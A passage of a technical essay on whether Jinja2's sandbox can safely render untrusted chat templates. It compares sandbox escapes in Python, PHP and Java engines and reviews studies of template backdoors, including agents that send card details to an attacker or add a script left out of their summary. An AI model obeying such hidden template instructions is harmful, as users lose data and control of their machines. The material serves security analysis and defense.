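Critics of the sandbox expect periods like the 74 days of Jinja2 3.1.5 to recur, however carefully the maintainers work. Their argument goes like this:

1. A template runs in the host program's process, where almost any Python object leads, through other objects, to modules that can open files or start programs.
2. The sandbox mostly lists what a template may not read, so a template can use whatever the list omits.
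3. Python and Jinja2 keep gaining methods, filters and internal routes. Each one stays safe only if somebody remembers to check it against the sandbox.
4. Sooner or later somebody forgets, so there will be more escapes.

### What the five escapes support

The claim about connected objects has the best support, because the tests for the two most recent `format` fixes start from a missing variable and reach Python's import function.

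The 2019 escape was possible because the developers overlooked `format_map` and left it off a list. Python had included the method since version 3.2, released in 2011.

The escapes through custom filters and `|attr` are better examples of overlooked routes. Version 3.1.5 opened one of these routes while closing another, so even a security fix can open a new route if nobody checks it.

The file-name escape supports the argument least, because even a perfect list of attributes wouldn't have prevented it. The same mistake can occur in any program that generates code. But the escape did arise from a newer Python feature, the f-string.

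The list has also lagged behind Python without causing a reported escape. Python 3.5 introduced a new type of coroutine in September 2015, but Jinja2 didn't block access to the frames of these coroutines until December 2016. A template could have used the gap only if the host program gave it a coroutine.

### Python's earlier sandboxes

Python once included a filter of this kind. The `rexec` module ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions and imports, and `Bastion` wrapped an object so that restricted code could call only some of its methods. By default, `Bastion` refused names that start with an underscore, a check that is still the core of Jinja2's rule.

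In 2001, Python 2.2 introduced new-style classes, which brought built-in types and programmers' own classes into one system. The change was unrelated to the filter but broke it, because restricted code could now escape in ways that the rexec and Bastion modules didn't block. Nobody had the time or interest to fix this. The developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3, in 2003, and left them out of Python 3.

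Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, tried again in 2010. A programmer called Tav had written a small sandbox and challenged other developers to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner still thought the idea was promising and built pysandbox on it. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) describes pysandbox's policy as an allowlist for built-in functions and a denylist for object attributes, an arrangement roughly like Jinja2's. He saw the weakness early, writing in *Add a frozendict builtin type* (Stinner, 2012) that "any omission would lead to a vulnerability".

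He gave up after three years. Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, lists what went wrong:

- Three months after the first release, somebody escaped by changing the dictionary that holds Python's built-in functions. Stinner blocked the usual ways to change a dictionary, and somebody then used `dict.__init__`, the method that sets one up.
- Seven months later, he removed the time limit because it couldn't interrupt long calculations in functions written in C.
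- In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two holes in less than a day. One used `compile`, a function that turns source text into code. When it meets a syntax error, Python's error message quotes the faulty line of the file, so an attacker could read any file on the disk line by line.
- The other used a context manager, an object that Python notifies when a block of code ends or fails. The notification includes a traceback, which leads to a frame, then to the frames of the trusted code outside the sandbox and their global variables.

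After the `compile` hole, Stinner decided that the design itself was wrong. He had blocked the functions that open files, but an unrelated function could still reveal what the files contained. Making sure that no others did would require a review of all of Python's core, including more than 126,000 lines of C in two directories alone. He concluded that a secure sandbox has to enclose the whole Python process. The pysandbox documentation now opens with a warning to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite".

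Stinner had hoped to add pysandbox to Python itself, but in a follow-up message he warned other core developers against trying. He also complained that by 2013 pysandbox's protections had made it hard to write anything more complex than simple arithmetic, because they forbade even deleting a dictionary entry. These limits matter less for chat templates, which do little beyond reading messages and joining strings.

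### RestrictedPython repeats the format flaw

RestrictedPython, which comes from the web application server Zope, resembles Jinja2's sandbox more closely. It compiles a subset of Python and replaces each attribute access with a call to a guard function. It also refuses attribute names that start with an underscore.

In August 2023, RestrictedPython's developers fixed the same flaw that Jinja2 had fixed in 2016 and 2019. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-41039* (2023), untrusted code could read attributes through `format`, `format_map` and `string.Formatter`, a class in Python's standard library. Every known version of RestrictedPython was vulnerable. Ronacher had published his warning to all Python programmers, with an example of a fix, six years and eight months earlier. If the developers of a security tool can miss a public warning for that long, relying on somebody to remember is a weakness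 in practice.

The flaw wasn't the only one:

- In July 2023, code could get a frame from a generator and follow it out of the restricted environment, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-37271* (2023).
- In 2024, code could read protected data through the `obj` attribute of an `AttributeError` and Python's `string` module, as NVD's *CVE-2024-47532 Detail* describes. Python 3.10 had added this attribute to help programmers find mistakes.
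- In January 2025, the fault lay in the Python interpreter. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) describes a bug in `try/except*`, a statement for handling groups of exceptions, that confused one type of object with another and let code bypass the restrictions.

RestrictedPython's developers fixed the last flaw by dropping support for the statement. Python 3.11 had introduced both the statement and the underlying bug. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025), RestrictedPython's developers thought Python's own developers should fix the bug, and some Python versions already had a fix. A filter with complete rules can therefore still fail if the interpreter doesn't behave as documented.

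### Why a ban on underscores isn't enough

Koeck (2026) reports a flaw in a Google service for simple web forms. The service compiled visitors' answers as Django templates. Django's template language resembles Jinja2's. It has no comparable sandbox, but it refuses names that start with an underscore and won't call methods marked `alters_data`.

The template could reach an object that represented a folder on the server. Koeck first used the object's ordinary methods to list folders and read files, including source code that contained production credentials. The method that lists a folder returns a generator, and the template could use the generator's frame and its global variables to reach every module the service had loaded.

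None of the names along this route starts with an underscore, so Django allowed all of them. Koeck used one of the modules to get a database token, then stored a form definition that the service ran as Python code.

Jinja2's sandbox would have blocked the step from the generator to its frame. It needs to block this step because any template can make a generator with the built-in `|map` filter. When Ronacher warned in 2016 that blocking underscores wasn't enough, he gave a coroutine's frame as one example. But the protection depends on a short list of types that the maintainers have to keep complete as Python changes.

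The list wouldn't have stopped Koeck from reading files. The method that returns a file's contents has an ordinary name and belongs to an ordinary object, so Jinja2's sandbox would also allow it if a host program passed such an object to a template.

### LangChain's warning

LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has used Jinja2's `SandboxedEnvironment` by default since version 0.0.329. But its developers call the sandboxing "a best-effort approach rather than a guarantee of security" in *jinja2_formatter*, and they tell users not to accept Jinja2 templates from untrusted sources.

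A later LangChain advisory, CIRCL's *GHSA-6qv9-48xg-fc7f*, concerns message objects that LangChain passed to its templates. A template could reach their `parse_raw` method, which builds an object from raw data. The sandbox allowed this because the method's name has no leading underscore. The developers made their environment stricter but still wrote, in text that Miggo reproduces, that the nature of template engines "makes comprehensive sandboxing challenging".

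The warning shows how much one large user trusts the sandbox, but it isn't evidence of another escape. In the `parse_raw` case, the sandbox applied its rules correctly to an object that LangChain shouldn't have exposed. Transformers avoids this problem by passing messages as dictionaries.

### Allowlists fail too

If the denylist were the main problem, sandboxes with allowlists should do much better. Twig, a PHP template engine whose syntax comes largely from Jinja, is a good test because the operator of a Twig sandbox lists the tags, filters, functions, methods and properties that templates may use. The *Twig Sandbox* documentation from Symfony, the project that maintains Twig, calls the sandbox the only security boundary for templates by untrusted authors.

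Twig 3.26.0, released in May 2026, fixed 13 flaws, most of them in the sandbox. Symfony's *Twig 3.26.0 released* rates two as critical because they let a template's author insert PHP code into the program that Twig generates. In one of the two, a single quote in a template's name ended a quoted string too early, a flaw that closely resembles Jinja2's file-name escape.

Another flaw took several releases to fix. A PHP object can have a `__toString` method, which PHP runs whenever it needs the object as text. The sandbox was supposed to check whether the policy allowed the call, but it did so only for kinds of expression on a hardcoded list, which omitted comparisons, ranges and several others. Twig's policy was an allowlist, but its enforcement had the same weakness as a denylist, because any kind of expression the developers had forgotten ran without a check.

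The developers replaced the list by having each kind of expression declare which of its parts PHP would convert to text. They forgot mapping keys, which left what Symfony calls a "residual bypass". Version 3.27.0 fixed this and four other flaws, according to Symfony's *Twig 3.27.0 released*. In November, the developers fixed more unchecked conversions, and Symfony's *Twig 3.31.1 released* (2026) traces three of them to changes in versions 3.21, 3.23 and 3.28. These three are clear examples of new features that nobody had fully checked against the sandbox.

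Twig's `column` filter had a flaw much like the `format` escapes. It passed objects to a built-in PHP function that read their properties without Twig's checks. These three releases addressed 18 ways around the policy in about six months, not counting the two code injections.

Twig's allowlist was also less complete than users had reason to think. The sandbox had never checked tests, such as `is even`, and it always allowed certain tags and functions, even if the operator hadn't listed them. In Symfony's account of the changes, Fabien Potencier, who leads Twig's development, writes that having no policy is better than having one that users must second-guess.

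Twig 4.0 gives untrusted templates an environment separate from the application's. Symfony's *Twig 4.0.0-beta1 released* (2026) announced a test version on 24 November. Potencier says the old arrangement shared too much across a security boundary. He also warns that an allowed filter or function still runs with all of PHP's powers, so developers need to check each one even with the new design.

Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software, has a sandbox for scripts in the Java-based language Groovy. It intercepts what a script does and compares it with a list of approved operations. An advisory of 25 November 2026 from Jenkins (2026) describes two ways around this:

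- The sandbox didn't check code that calculates the starting value of a field in an interface. A user who was allowed to run sandboxed scripts could therefore run any code on the main Jenkins server.
- Groovy's `@Builder` annotation generates code during compilation and can name a class to help with this. In September, the developers had blocked the use of arbitrary classes, but the block didn't work if a script wrote the annotation's name in a partly shortened form. Groovy then created an object of the named class before the sandbox took effect.

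The second attack needs a suitable class to be present, which Jenkins considers rare. It is much like the `format_map` escape, since in both cases the developers blocked something under one name but missed another name for it.

Flaws in the Twig and Jenkins sandboxes, which use allowlists, weaken the claim that the denylist is to blame. An allowlist works only if every route goes through it, and developers of both kinds of sandbox have overlooked routes. An allowlist can still limit the damage from a mistake. Symfony describes the five flaws in Twig 3.27.0 as gaps in the policy that could reveal data, rather than direct ways to run code. PHP objects have no equivalent of `__globals__`, so reading one forbidden property doesn't usually give access to the whole program, as it can in Python.

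### How much carries over to a template language

Supporters of Jinja2's sandbox can reply that most of these failures occurred in sandboxes for general programming languages. A template can't define a class, import a module or handle an exception. Here are the main Python failures described above, compared with what a Jinja2 template can do:

| Failure | Could a Jinja2 template do the same? |
|---|---|
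| pysandbox, 2010: code changed the dictionary of built-in functions | Only if another flaw gave it the dictionary |
| pysandbox, 2013: `compile` revealed lines of files | No, unless the host program supplied `compile` |
| pysandbox, 2013: a context manager received a traceback | No, the language can't use context managers |
| RestrictedPython, July 2023: a generator led to frames | It can make a generator, but the sandbox blocks the frame |
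| RestrictedPython, August 2023: format strings read attributes | Yes, before Jinja2's fixes |
| RestrictedPython, 2024: an `AttributeError` exposed an object | Only if the host program passed it the exception, since a template can't catch one |
| RestrictedPython, 2025: a bug in `try/except*` | No, the language has no such statement |

The reply is right about five of the seven cases in the table, because the template language lacks something that each of those attacks needs. Stinner's argument that somebody must review all of Python also only partly applies, because a template can reach far fewer functions than a program in pysandbox could.

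The other two cases both involve reading attributes, which templates must be able to do. A small language reduces the number of routes, but each one still leads into the same Python process. Filters add more routes because they are ordinary Python functions that can do things the template language can't.

Python's developers discussed the same question in 2013. Glenn Linderman suggested that a restricted subset of Python, checked by a compiler, might still be useful (quoted in Coghlan 2013, *The pysandbox project is broken*). Jinja2 is close to that idea. Nick Coghlan, another core developer, was more pessimistic. He had written in an earlier reply that the only protections he remotely trusted were those provided by the operating system or platform, and that even Lua, a much smaller language than Python, is hard to secure within a process.

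A 2026 flaw in JinJava, an engine that runs Jinja templates in Java, gives Coghlan's view some support. Mondoo describes the flaw, CVE-2026-25526, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. When a template looped over an object's properties, the `for` tag called methods without applying the sandbox's restrictions. An attacker could also bypass the list of permitted types by creating objects with a JSON tool. The template language was about as small as Jinja2's, but templates could still escape the sandbox through the Java objects behind it.

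### Is five escapes a good record?

Five known escapes in the ten years since December 2016 may seem a fair record for widely used software. Two of them had unusual requirements (a suitable custom filter and a chosen file name), while the other three needed only control of the template.

The number of escapes is a poor guide to how long each one was available. On Python 3, a template could use `format` or `format_map` to get around the sandbox from at least July 2011 until April 2019, about 93 months. The direct `|attr` route adds about two more months. A known flaw that required only control of the template was therefore open for about 95 of the 185 months from July 2011 to December 2026, roughly half the time.

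Most of that exposure is old, however. Since April 2019, the known direct routes have been open only for the 74 days when 3.1.5 was the latest version, unless a user or distributor was slow to update. This recent record is much better, and it is more relevant to chat templates, which didn't exist before 2023.

It's tempting to use the three direct escapes to estimate the risk of another. If they occurred at random at a steady rate of three in ten years, the chance of at least one more in the next five would be

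1 − e^(−0.3 × 5) = 1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.78

or 78%. But three cases are very few, and the rate depends on how many people are looking as well as how many flaws there are. The calculation is a reason to plan for another escape, not a reliable forecast.

The number of known flaws in a sandbox can depend heavily on how much people have searched for them. Twig's sandbox dates from 2009, and some of the gaps its developers closed in 2026 had been there for years. Symfony's credits for version 3.26.0 include Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, and the security company Anvil Secure, which worked with Claude. A count of Twig's known flaws a year earlier would have made its sandbox look much safer than it was.

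Jinja2 might hold up better under the same scrutiny, because its template language changes slowly, while several of Twig's flaws came from recent additions. But Jinja2 runs on Python, which keeps changing. Python 3.14 came out in October 2025, seven months after Jinja2 3.1.6, so Jinja2's developers couldn't have tested that version's checks against the finished Python release before shipping them. The lack of newly reported escapes since March 2025 would be stronger evidence that the sandbox is reliable if someone had published a thorough search that found none.

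## The case that harmful templates need no escape

The first two views disagree about whether Jinja2 can reliably confine a template to formatting text. According to the third view, a template confined to formatting text can still do harm. A chat template's job is to write the model's input, so a hostile template can follow all the sandbox's rules and still add an instruction that the user never sees.

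*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, July 2025) describes an attack that needs no sandbox escape. In its demonstration, an altered template made Microsoft's Phi-4-mini add a malicious script to web pages it wrote, while the model answered requests for jokes or recipes normally. Two studies from February 2026 measured how well these attacks work, and in November 2026 a researcher found examples in models that people had downloaded.

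### Why the sandbox allows it

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Fogel and colleagues define a template backdoor in roughly this way:

T′(m) = p ⊕ T(m) if the latest user message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, T′ is the altered template, and p is the attacker's instruction. T′ puts p in a system message, ahead of any instructions from the operator. Developers train models to prioritize system messages over user messages, so the attacker's instruction gets the most authority.

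An attack of this kind takes four steps, and ordinary templates take all of them too:

| Step | Why ordinary templates do it | What the sandbox checks |
|---|---|---|
| Loop over the messages | To format each one | Nothing |
| Read a message's role and content | To copy them into the output | Nothing, because they are existing dictionary items |
| Search a message for a phrase | To find the markers around a model's reasoning, for example | Nothing, because the search goes straight to Python |
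| Add a sentence to the output | To describe tools or supply a default system message | Nothing |

The attack breaks none of the sandbox's rules for attributes and calls. A strict allowlist wouldn't stop it either, since the template only needs to read `role` and `content`. Stopping it would require judging what the added sentence means.

Templates can also remove or rewrite text. Elliott's examples are a template that drops every system message, including the operator's safety rules, and one that changes "do not" to "please" in the user's messages.

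### How often models follow the hidden instruction

The attacker in Fogel and colleagues' study downloads a GGUF file, replaces its template and publishes the modified file. The attacker needs no access to the training data or the victim's computer, and leaves the weights unchanged. The victim is a developer who assumes that the template is the original. The attacker picks a trigger that victims are likely to type themselves.

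The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions per combination. The trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers.

The models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average with the clean template and no trigger, but only 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Either the trigger or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

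The effect varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly.

In a second test, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. No model did so without the trigger. When the trigger was present, the average success rate was about 90% for a visible address, 81% for one hidden in an HTML comment and 67% for an encoded one. The encoded version never worked on Llama-3.1-8B but always worked on three other models.

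The researchers repeated the tests with three models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results differed little between engines. This matters for the second view because even llama.cpp, which renders templates without Python, has to let them produce the prompt.

Wang and colleagues left the search for the trigger to the model. Their template always adds an instruction of the form "if the sentence contains this trigger, classify it as that label" to the system message. In the notation used earlier for a single turn, the system message becomes

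x = b ⊕ r ⊕ m ⊕ i ⊕ e

where i is the added instruction. This makes the template simpler, but the instruction appears in every prompt, so anyone who prints the finished prompt can see it even without knowing the trigger.

They tested six open models on five sets of texts to classify, such as film reviews, text messages and news articles. One version of the attack used the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger, and the other used the sentence "I watched this movie". They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a text containing the trigger the attacker's label. Each test set had equal numbers of every class, so even an unaffected model that classified perfectly would "succeed" at a rate of one divided by the number of classes. These are some of the results for the single word:

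| Test set | Classes | Rate without an attack | Llama-3.1-70B | Phi-3.5-mini | Lowest of three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 50% | 99.6% | 47.0% | 100% |
| SMS (spam) | 2 | 50% | 100% | 64.8% | 100% |
| AGNews (news) | 4 | 25% | 99.97% | 79.4% | 100% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 7.1% | 93.9% | 54.7% | 99.9% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 6 | 16.7% | 35.6% | 30.7% | 92.5% |

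The trigger sentence also reached 100% in some cases, but its results varied just as widely on the open models.

Outsiders can't change the templates of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 as their providers serve them, so Wang and colleagues put the instruction directly into the system prompt. The last column therefore shows how faithfully these models follow such an instruction, but it does not show that an attacker could deliver it to them.

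A high success rate can also come from a clumsy attack. On the spam test, Mistral-Small gave 99.75% of the triggered messages the attacker's label, but its accuracy on clean messages fell from 77.25% to 51.75%. With two equally common classes, a model that gave every message the same label would score 50%. Mistral-Small was probably doing nearly that, and a user would soon notice.

Both teams conclude that models that follow instructions better are easier to attack this way. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link, and their figures include exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B, which resisted the factual attack better than the older Qwen2.5-7B. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but current models also have to follow system messages to be useful.

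### Scanners and comparison with the original

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for known malware and for data that runs code when a program loads it. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models, which they later removed. They documented one completed scan, of a Phi-4 model, and it raised no warning. Wang and colleagues also report that the platform's scans missed their templates. The scans missed these templates because none of the scanners checks for harmful instructions written in plain English.

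Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o whether each of 40 altered templates contained malicious instructions, asking five times per template. Only 15 of the 200 answers were correct. GPT-4o flagged none of the clean templates. It is now an old model, and the researchers gave it only one set of instructions, so a current model might do much better.

A more direct approach is to compare the template with the original developer's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their cryptographic hashes and shows every line that differs. An added instruction then stands out, even if it is only a few lines in a template of several hundred.

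The comparison has to use the file that the program will load. According to Fogel, Hugging Face's website in 2025 displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean template there and a harmful one in the other files. Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for downloading models they trust. Elliott adds that the comparison should cover the raw bytes, because some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but readable to a model.

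Fogel and colleagues admit two limits to comparing a template with its original. The user needs an original they can trust, and a tool that reported every difference would raise too many false alarms, because many organisations change templates for good reasons. The ggufdoctor survey described earlier ran into both problems, as some popular repositories produced different prompts from the original and many others had no original available for comparison.

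People can still review the differences between templates once the duplicates are removed. *Trust at Inference Time* (Hodgkinson) describes a survey of about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. Downloading only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file and grouping identical templates left about 50 templates worth inspecting, none of which was malicious.

To avoid needing an original, Fogel and colleagues propose searching for a combination of three warning signs:

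- a loop over the messages
- a condition that compares a user's message with a specific phrase
- text that the template adds to the system message if the condition is true

Each is common on its own, but the combination is suspicious if the added text contains a web address, a claim of authority or an order to keep something secret. The researchers say such a scanner would have caught both altered GGUF files in their evaluation. They concede that an attacker could evade it by disguising the trigger or spreading the condition over several parts of the template.

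A scanner that checks only a template's conditions would miss some undisguised attacks. Wang and colleagues' template has no condition, because the model detects the trigger. A scanner therefore also has to examine text that a template adds every time, and legitimate templates add such text too.

### Templates that protect the model

Fogel and colleagues also wrote a template meant to protect the model. It removes role markers from the user's text, so that a user can't fake a system message, and labels the text as untrusted. They tested it on one model from each family with 100 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and 100 harmless questions.

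| Setup | Average share of jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|
| No added protection | 61% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 67% |
| Protective template | 69% |
| Both | 73% |

The models refused only one harmless question in the experiment. But the benefit varied between models. The template alone made no difference to Mistral, and Llama refused fewer jailbreaks with both protections than with the system prompt alone. The experiment supports the researchers' argument that platforms should control who writes templates instead of restricting what templates can do. The protective template offers no defense against a hostile one, which would replace it.

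### Exhausting processor time and memory

A template can also do harm without escaping the sandbox by using up the server's resources. The sandbox limits the size of each range but not the total work a template does, and Jinja2's maintainers leave time and memory limits to the host program.

The best-documented case is vLLM's CVE-2025-61620, in which the hostile template came with a request rather than with a model. GitHub's *GHSA-6FVQ-23CW-5628* (2025) explains why blocking the `chat_template` parameter wasn't enough. The server merged the sender's `chat_template_kwargs` into a Python dictionary of its own rendering settings, including the template. If the sender's arguments contained a `chat_template` entry, it replaced the server's.

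The flaw affected versions from 0.5.1 until the fix in 0.11.0. Red Hat scored it 6.5 out of 10, with a high risk to availability and none to confidentiality or integrity. Jinja2's sandbox wouldn't have prevented the attack, because it allows nested loops, though Red Hat partly blames a lack of sandboxing.

A related flaw didn't need a hostile template. According to OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025), any user who could log in to the server could send a request that turned on a setting that made vLLM convert the text into tokens while applying the template. If the input was long enough, this blocked all other requests until the conversion finished.

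A template inside a downloaded model could stall a server in the same way, though its author would gain little beyond the disruption. The operator can contain this harm by rendering the template under strict limits on time and memory. Those limits don't stop a template from adding a hidden instruction, because doing so takes almost no time.

### The first attacks on real users

Hodgkinson's survey had found no attacks in January, but there were some by November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims is unknown, despite the title, because one person can download a model several times and not everyone who downloads a model runs it.

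Three of the models, from an account called timdedid, targeted agents, programs that let a model use tools such as a command line. If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The phrase was "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so almost any user would have typed it before long.

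The other two, from an account called Mir2k, contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The attacker had appended the program to the model file after the weights, where inference engines don't read. On 26 November, the attacker changed the templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command that extracted and started the program. A user still had to copy and run the command. These templates had no trigger, so a scanner that required all three of Fogel and colleagues' warning signs would have missed them.

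Düzgün points out that neither attack needed to escape the template engine. All five repositories were offline by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). An identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama's model library, whose page showed 173 downloads.

### Corrupted answers and captured machines

Supporters of the sandbox can reply that an escape is still worse than a backdoor. A backdoor corrupts the model's answers, but an escape that runs code can take over the machine, including its files, passwords and every user's conversations. An escape also doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, while a hidden instruction fails if the model doesn't follow it or the user spots the wrong answer. Backdoors are therefore no reason to neglect the sandbox, and the flaws in llama-cpp-python and SGLang would have been just as serious if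 template backdoors were impossible.

This reply is convincing for a chatbot that only produces text. An agent can run the model's output as a command, so corrupting that output may be enough to take over a machine.

Fogel and colleagues tested this with two widely used agents. The first, browser-use, controls a web browser. They had it shop at a mock store with fake card details. The trigger was the text of the payment form. In all four trials, the agent sent the name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials without a payment form, it sent nothing.

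The second agent, OpenHands, writes software. In five trials, the researchers asked it to make a web application "production ready", which was the trigger. The agent made the requested improvements but also added a script from the attacker's server, which it didn't mention in its summary. When someone opened the finished application, the script stole login data from their browser.

With so few trials, these demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. Two standard sets of agent tasks give a better idea. The table shows how often an agent with the altered template did what the attacker wanted:

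| Tasks | Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Mistral-8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3-8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | Mistral-8B | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | GPT-OSS-20B | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | Qwen3-8B | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B rarely refused the hidden instruction. It more often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it acted, so its low rate doesn't mean that it recognised the attack. The other two models also received the attacker's tool call ready to use, and the researchers think that doing the same for Qwen3-8B would probably close much of the gap.

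Fogel and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack bypassed every defence they tested, which slightly overstates their results. Most of the defences barely changed the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B, because they guard against instructions in web pages, e-mails and other outside data, not in the system message. One defence did reduce that rate on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks.

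Even with an agent, a backdoor and an escape give an attacker different access. The model often runs on a server while the agent's tools run on the user's computer. An escape then takes over the server but doesn't directly control the user's computer, which a hidden instruction can reach through the agent's tools. The user can limit what a hidden instruction achieves by giving the agent fewer tools, running them in an isolated environment or approving each command before it runs. These precautions don't stop a template that has escaped into the server's process.

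## What divides the three views, and how the alternatives compare

The three views disagree about how likely another escape is, how much an attacker would gain from one, and whether any alternative would work better with acceptable drawbacks. But supporters of the sandbox don't claim that it keeps hidden instructions out of a prompt, and its critics don't deny that the current version blocks every published escape.

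### Whether further escapes are likely

Both critics and supporters of the sandbox can cite Jinja2's record. It includes five escapes, one of which became easier because of an earlier fix. No new escapes have been reported since March 2025, but how much that counts in the sandbox's favor depends on how hard people have looked.

Wasmtime also runs code in a sandbox, in its case programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format. In spring 2026, its maintainers spent three weeks searching it for security flaws with AI agents, which confirmed suspected bugs by reproducing them. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the search found 11 flaws, two of them critical. With one more that a user had reported, the project published 12 advisories in a day, three times as many as in all of 2025. The agents found less after the first week and nothing new after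 the second.

In October the maintainers fixed two more critical flaws that the search had missed, both in a compiler it had concentrated on. According to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026), ARM64 machines with the April fixes were still vulnerable to one of them.

Mathematical proof also has limits. Researchers had formally verified some of the compiler's translation rules, but one of April's critical flaws got through because nobody had updated the formal model to match a later version of the code. After the maintainers updated the model, the verification detected the flaw.

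A similar search of Jinja2 would take much less work because the sandbox file is short, although the compiler and filters need checking too. Researchers could run current AI models on versions 3.1.4, 3.1.5 and 3.1.6. A search that works should rediscover the known escapes in the two older versions. The models may have learned those escapes in training, so the researchers should also plant a few new flaws.

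If the search then found an escape in 3.1.6, the critics would be right on this point. If it found only the planted flaws, the supporters' case would be much stronger, but only for the Python versions tested. Somebody would have to repeat the search for each new Python release.

### What an escape gains in an inference server

An escaped template can use whatever the rendering process holds or can reach. In an inference server, that usually includes:

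| In the process or within reach | Value to the template's author |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Little if the attacker published the model, more if the operator has since trained it on private data |
| Credentials | Tokens for downloading restricted models, keys for cloud storage, and the keys that clients use to log in |
| Other users' requests | A busy server handles many conversations at once, so their prompts and answers are in memory together |
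| Network access | A way to reach databases and internal services that outsiders can't contact |

An attacker may get some of this without running code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-65106*, which describes a flaw in LangChain's prompt templates, warns that reading attributes could expose environment variables and configuration data. Operators often pass keys to a server as environment variables, which any code in the process can read.

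Code execution gives an attacker much more, including control over the answers the server sends to everyone. A template can lead to code execution even on a hosted service. *Achieving remote code execution in LangSmith Playground using unsafe template formatting* describes how 0xn3va first tested the service with a small Jinja2 template, which the service rendered.

What an attacker gains also depends on how the operator has set up the server. Some servers render templates in a web front end and run the model in another process. An attacker who escapes the sandbox then reaches the process that handles users' requests and login keys, not the one that holds the weights. On a laptop, the attacker has no other users to spy on, but the model's process can usually read the owner's files. An attacker gets far less if the server runs in a container with no stored keys and no outgoing connections.

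These differences explain why sensible people can judge the same flaw differently. A test could replace much of the guesswork. Researchers would install popular inference servers with their default settings and Jinja2 3.1.5, add fake keys and conversations, and load a model whose template uses the known `|attr` escape. They would record which of the fake data the template could read and whether it could also run code.

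### A template for comparing the alternatives

Four measures could replace the default sandbox or add to it. This short template shows what each would break:

```jinja
{% for message in messages %}
{{ message.role + ': ' + message.content.split(marker)[-1].strip() }}
{% endfor %}
```

Here `marker` stands for the text that some models put between their reasoning and their answer. The template splits each message at the marker, keeps the last part and strips the spaces around it. If a message has no marker, `split` returns a list with the whole message as its only entry, so the template keeps all the text. If an assistant message consists of "Two and two make four", the marker and " 4", the template turns it into "assistant: 4".

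### A stricter subclass

The smallest change is to make the sandbox refuse more. LangChain's developers tried this in November 2025. They were fixing a vulnerability in another kind of template, which used Python's format fields and let a field read an object's internals. As a precaution, they also replaced the Jinja2 sandbox with a subclass, `_RestrictedSandboxedEnvironment`. CIRCL's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2025) explains that the subclass allowed only simple variables, such as `{{ question }}`, and raised a `SecurityError` for any attribute or method, so even `{{ msg.content }}` failed.

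The subclass lasted less than three weeks. By 9 December, the developers had restored the ordinary sandbox in langchain-core 1.1.3, because the ban had broken existing templates without fixing a direct vulnerability. They again relied on their advice to use Jinja2 only with trusted templates.

After the episode, a comment in the code still wrongly described the ordinary sandbox as blocking all attributes and methods. LangChain's *fix(core): correct misleading jinja2 sandboxing comment* later corrected it, noting that developers might have relied on the sandbox to render untrustworthy templates.

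Under LangChain's ban, the example would fail at `message.role`, the first attribute it reads. A developer could write a milder ban by overriding `is_safe_attribute` to always return false. The template would then get past `message.role`, because messages are dictionaries and the sandbox returns dictionary items without calling that method. But `split` is a string attribute, so the template would get the placeholder and fail when it tried to call it. The template's author could replace `strip` with the built-in `|trim` filter, but Jinja2 has no built-in filter for splitting a string.

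An allowlist of harmless methods is more practical:

```python
ALLOWED = {"strip", "split", "startswith", "endswith"}

class ChatEnvironment(ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment):
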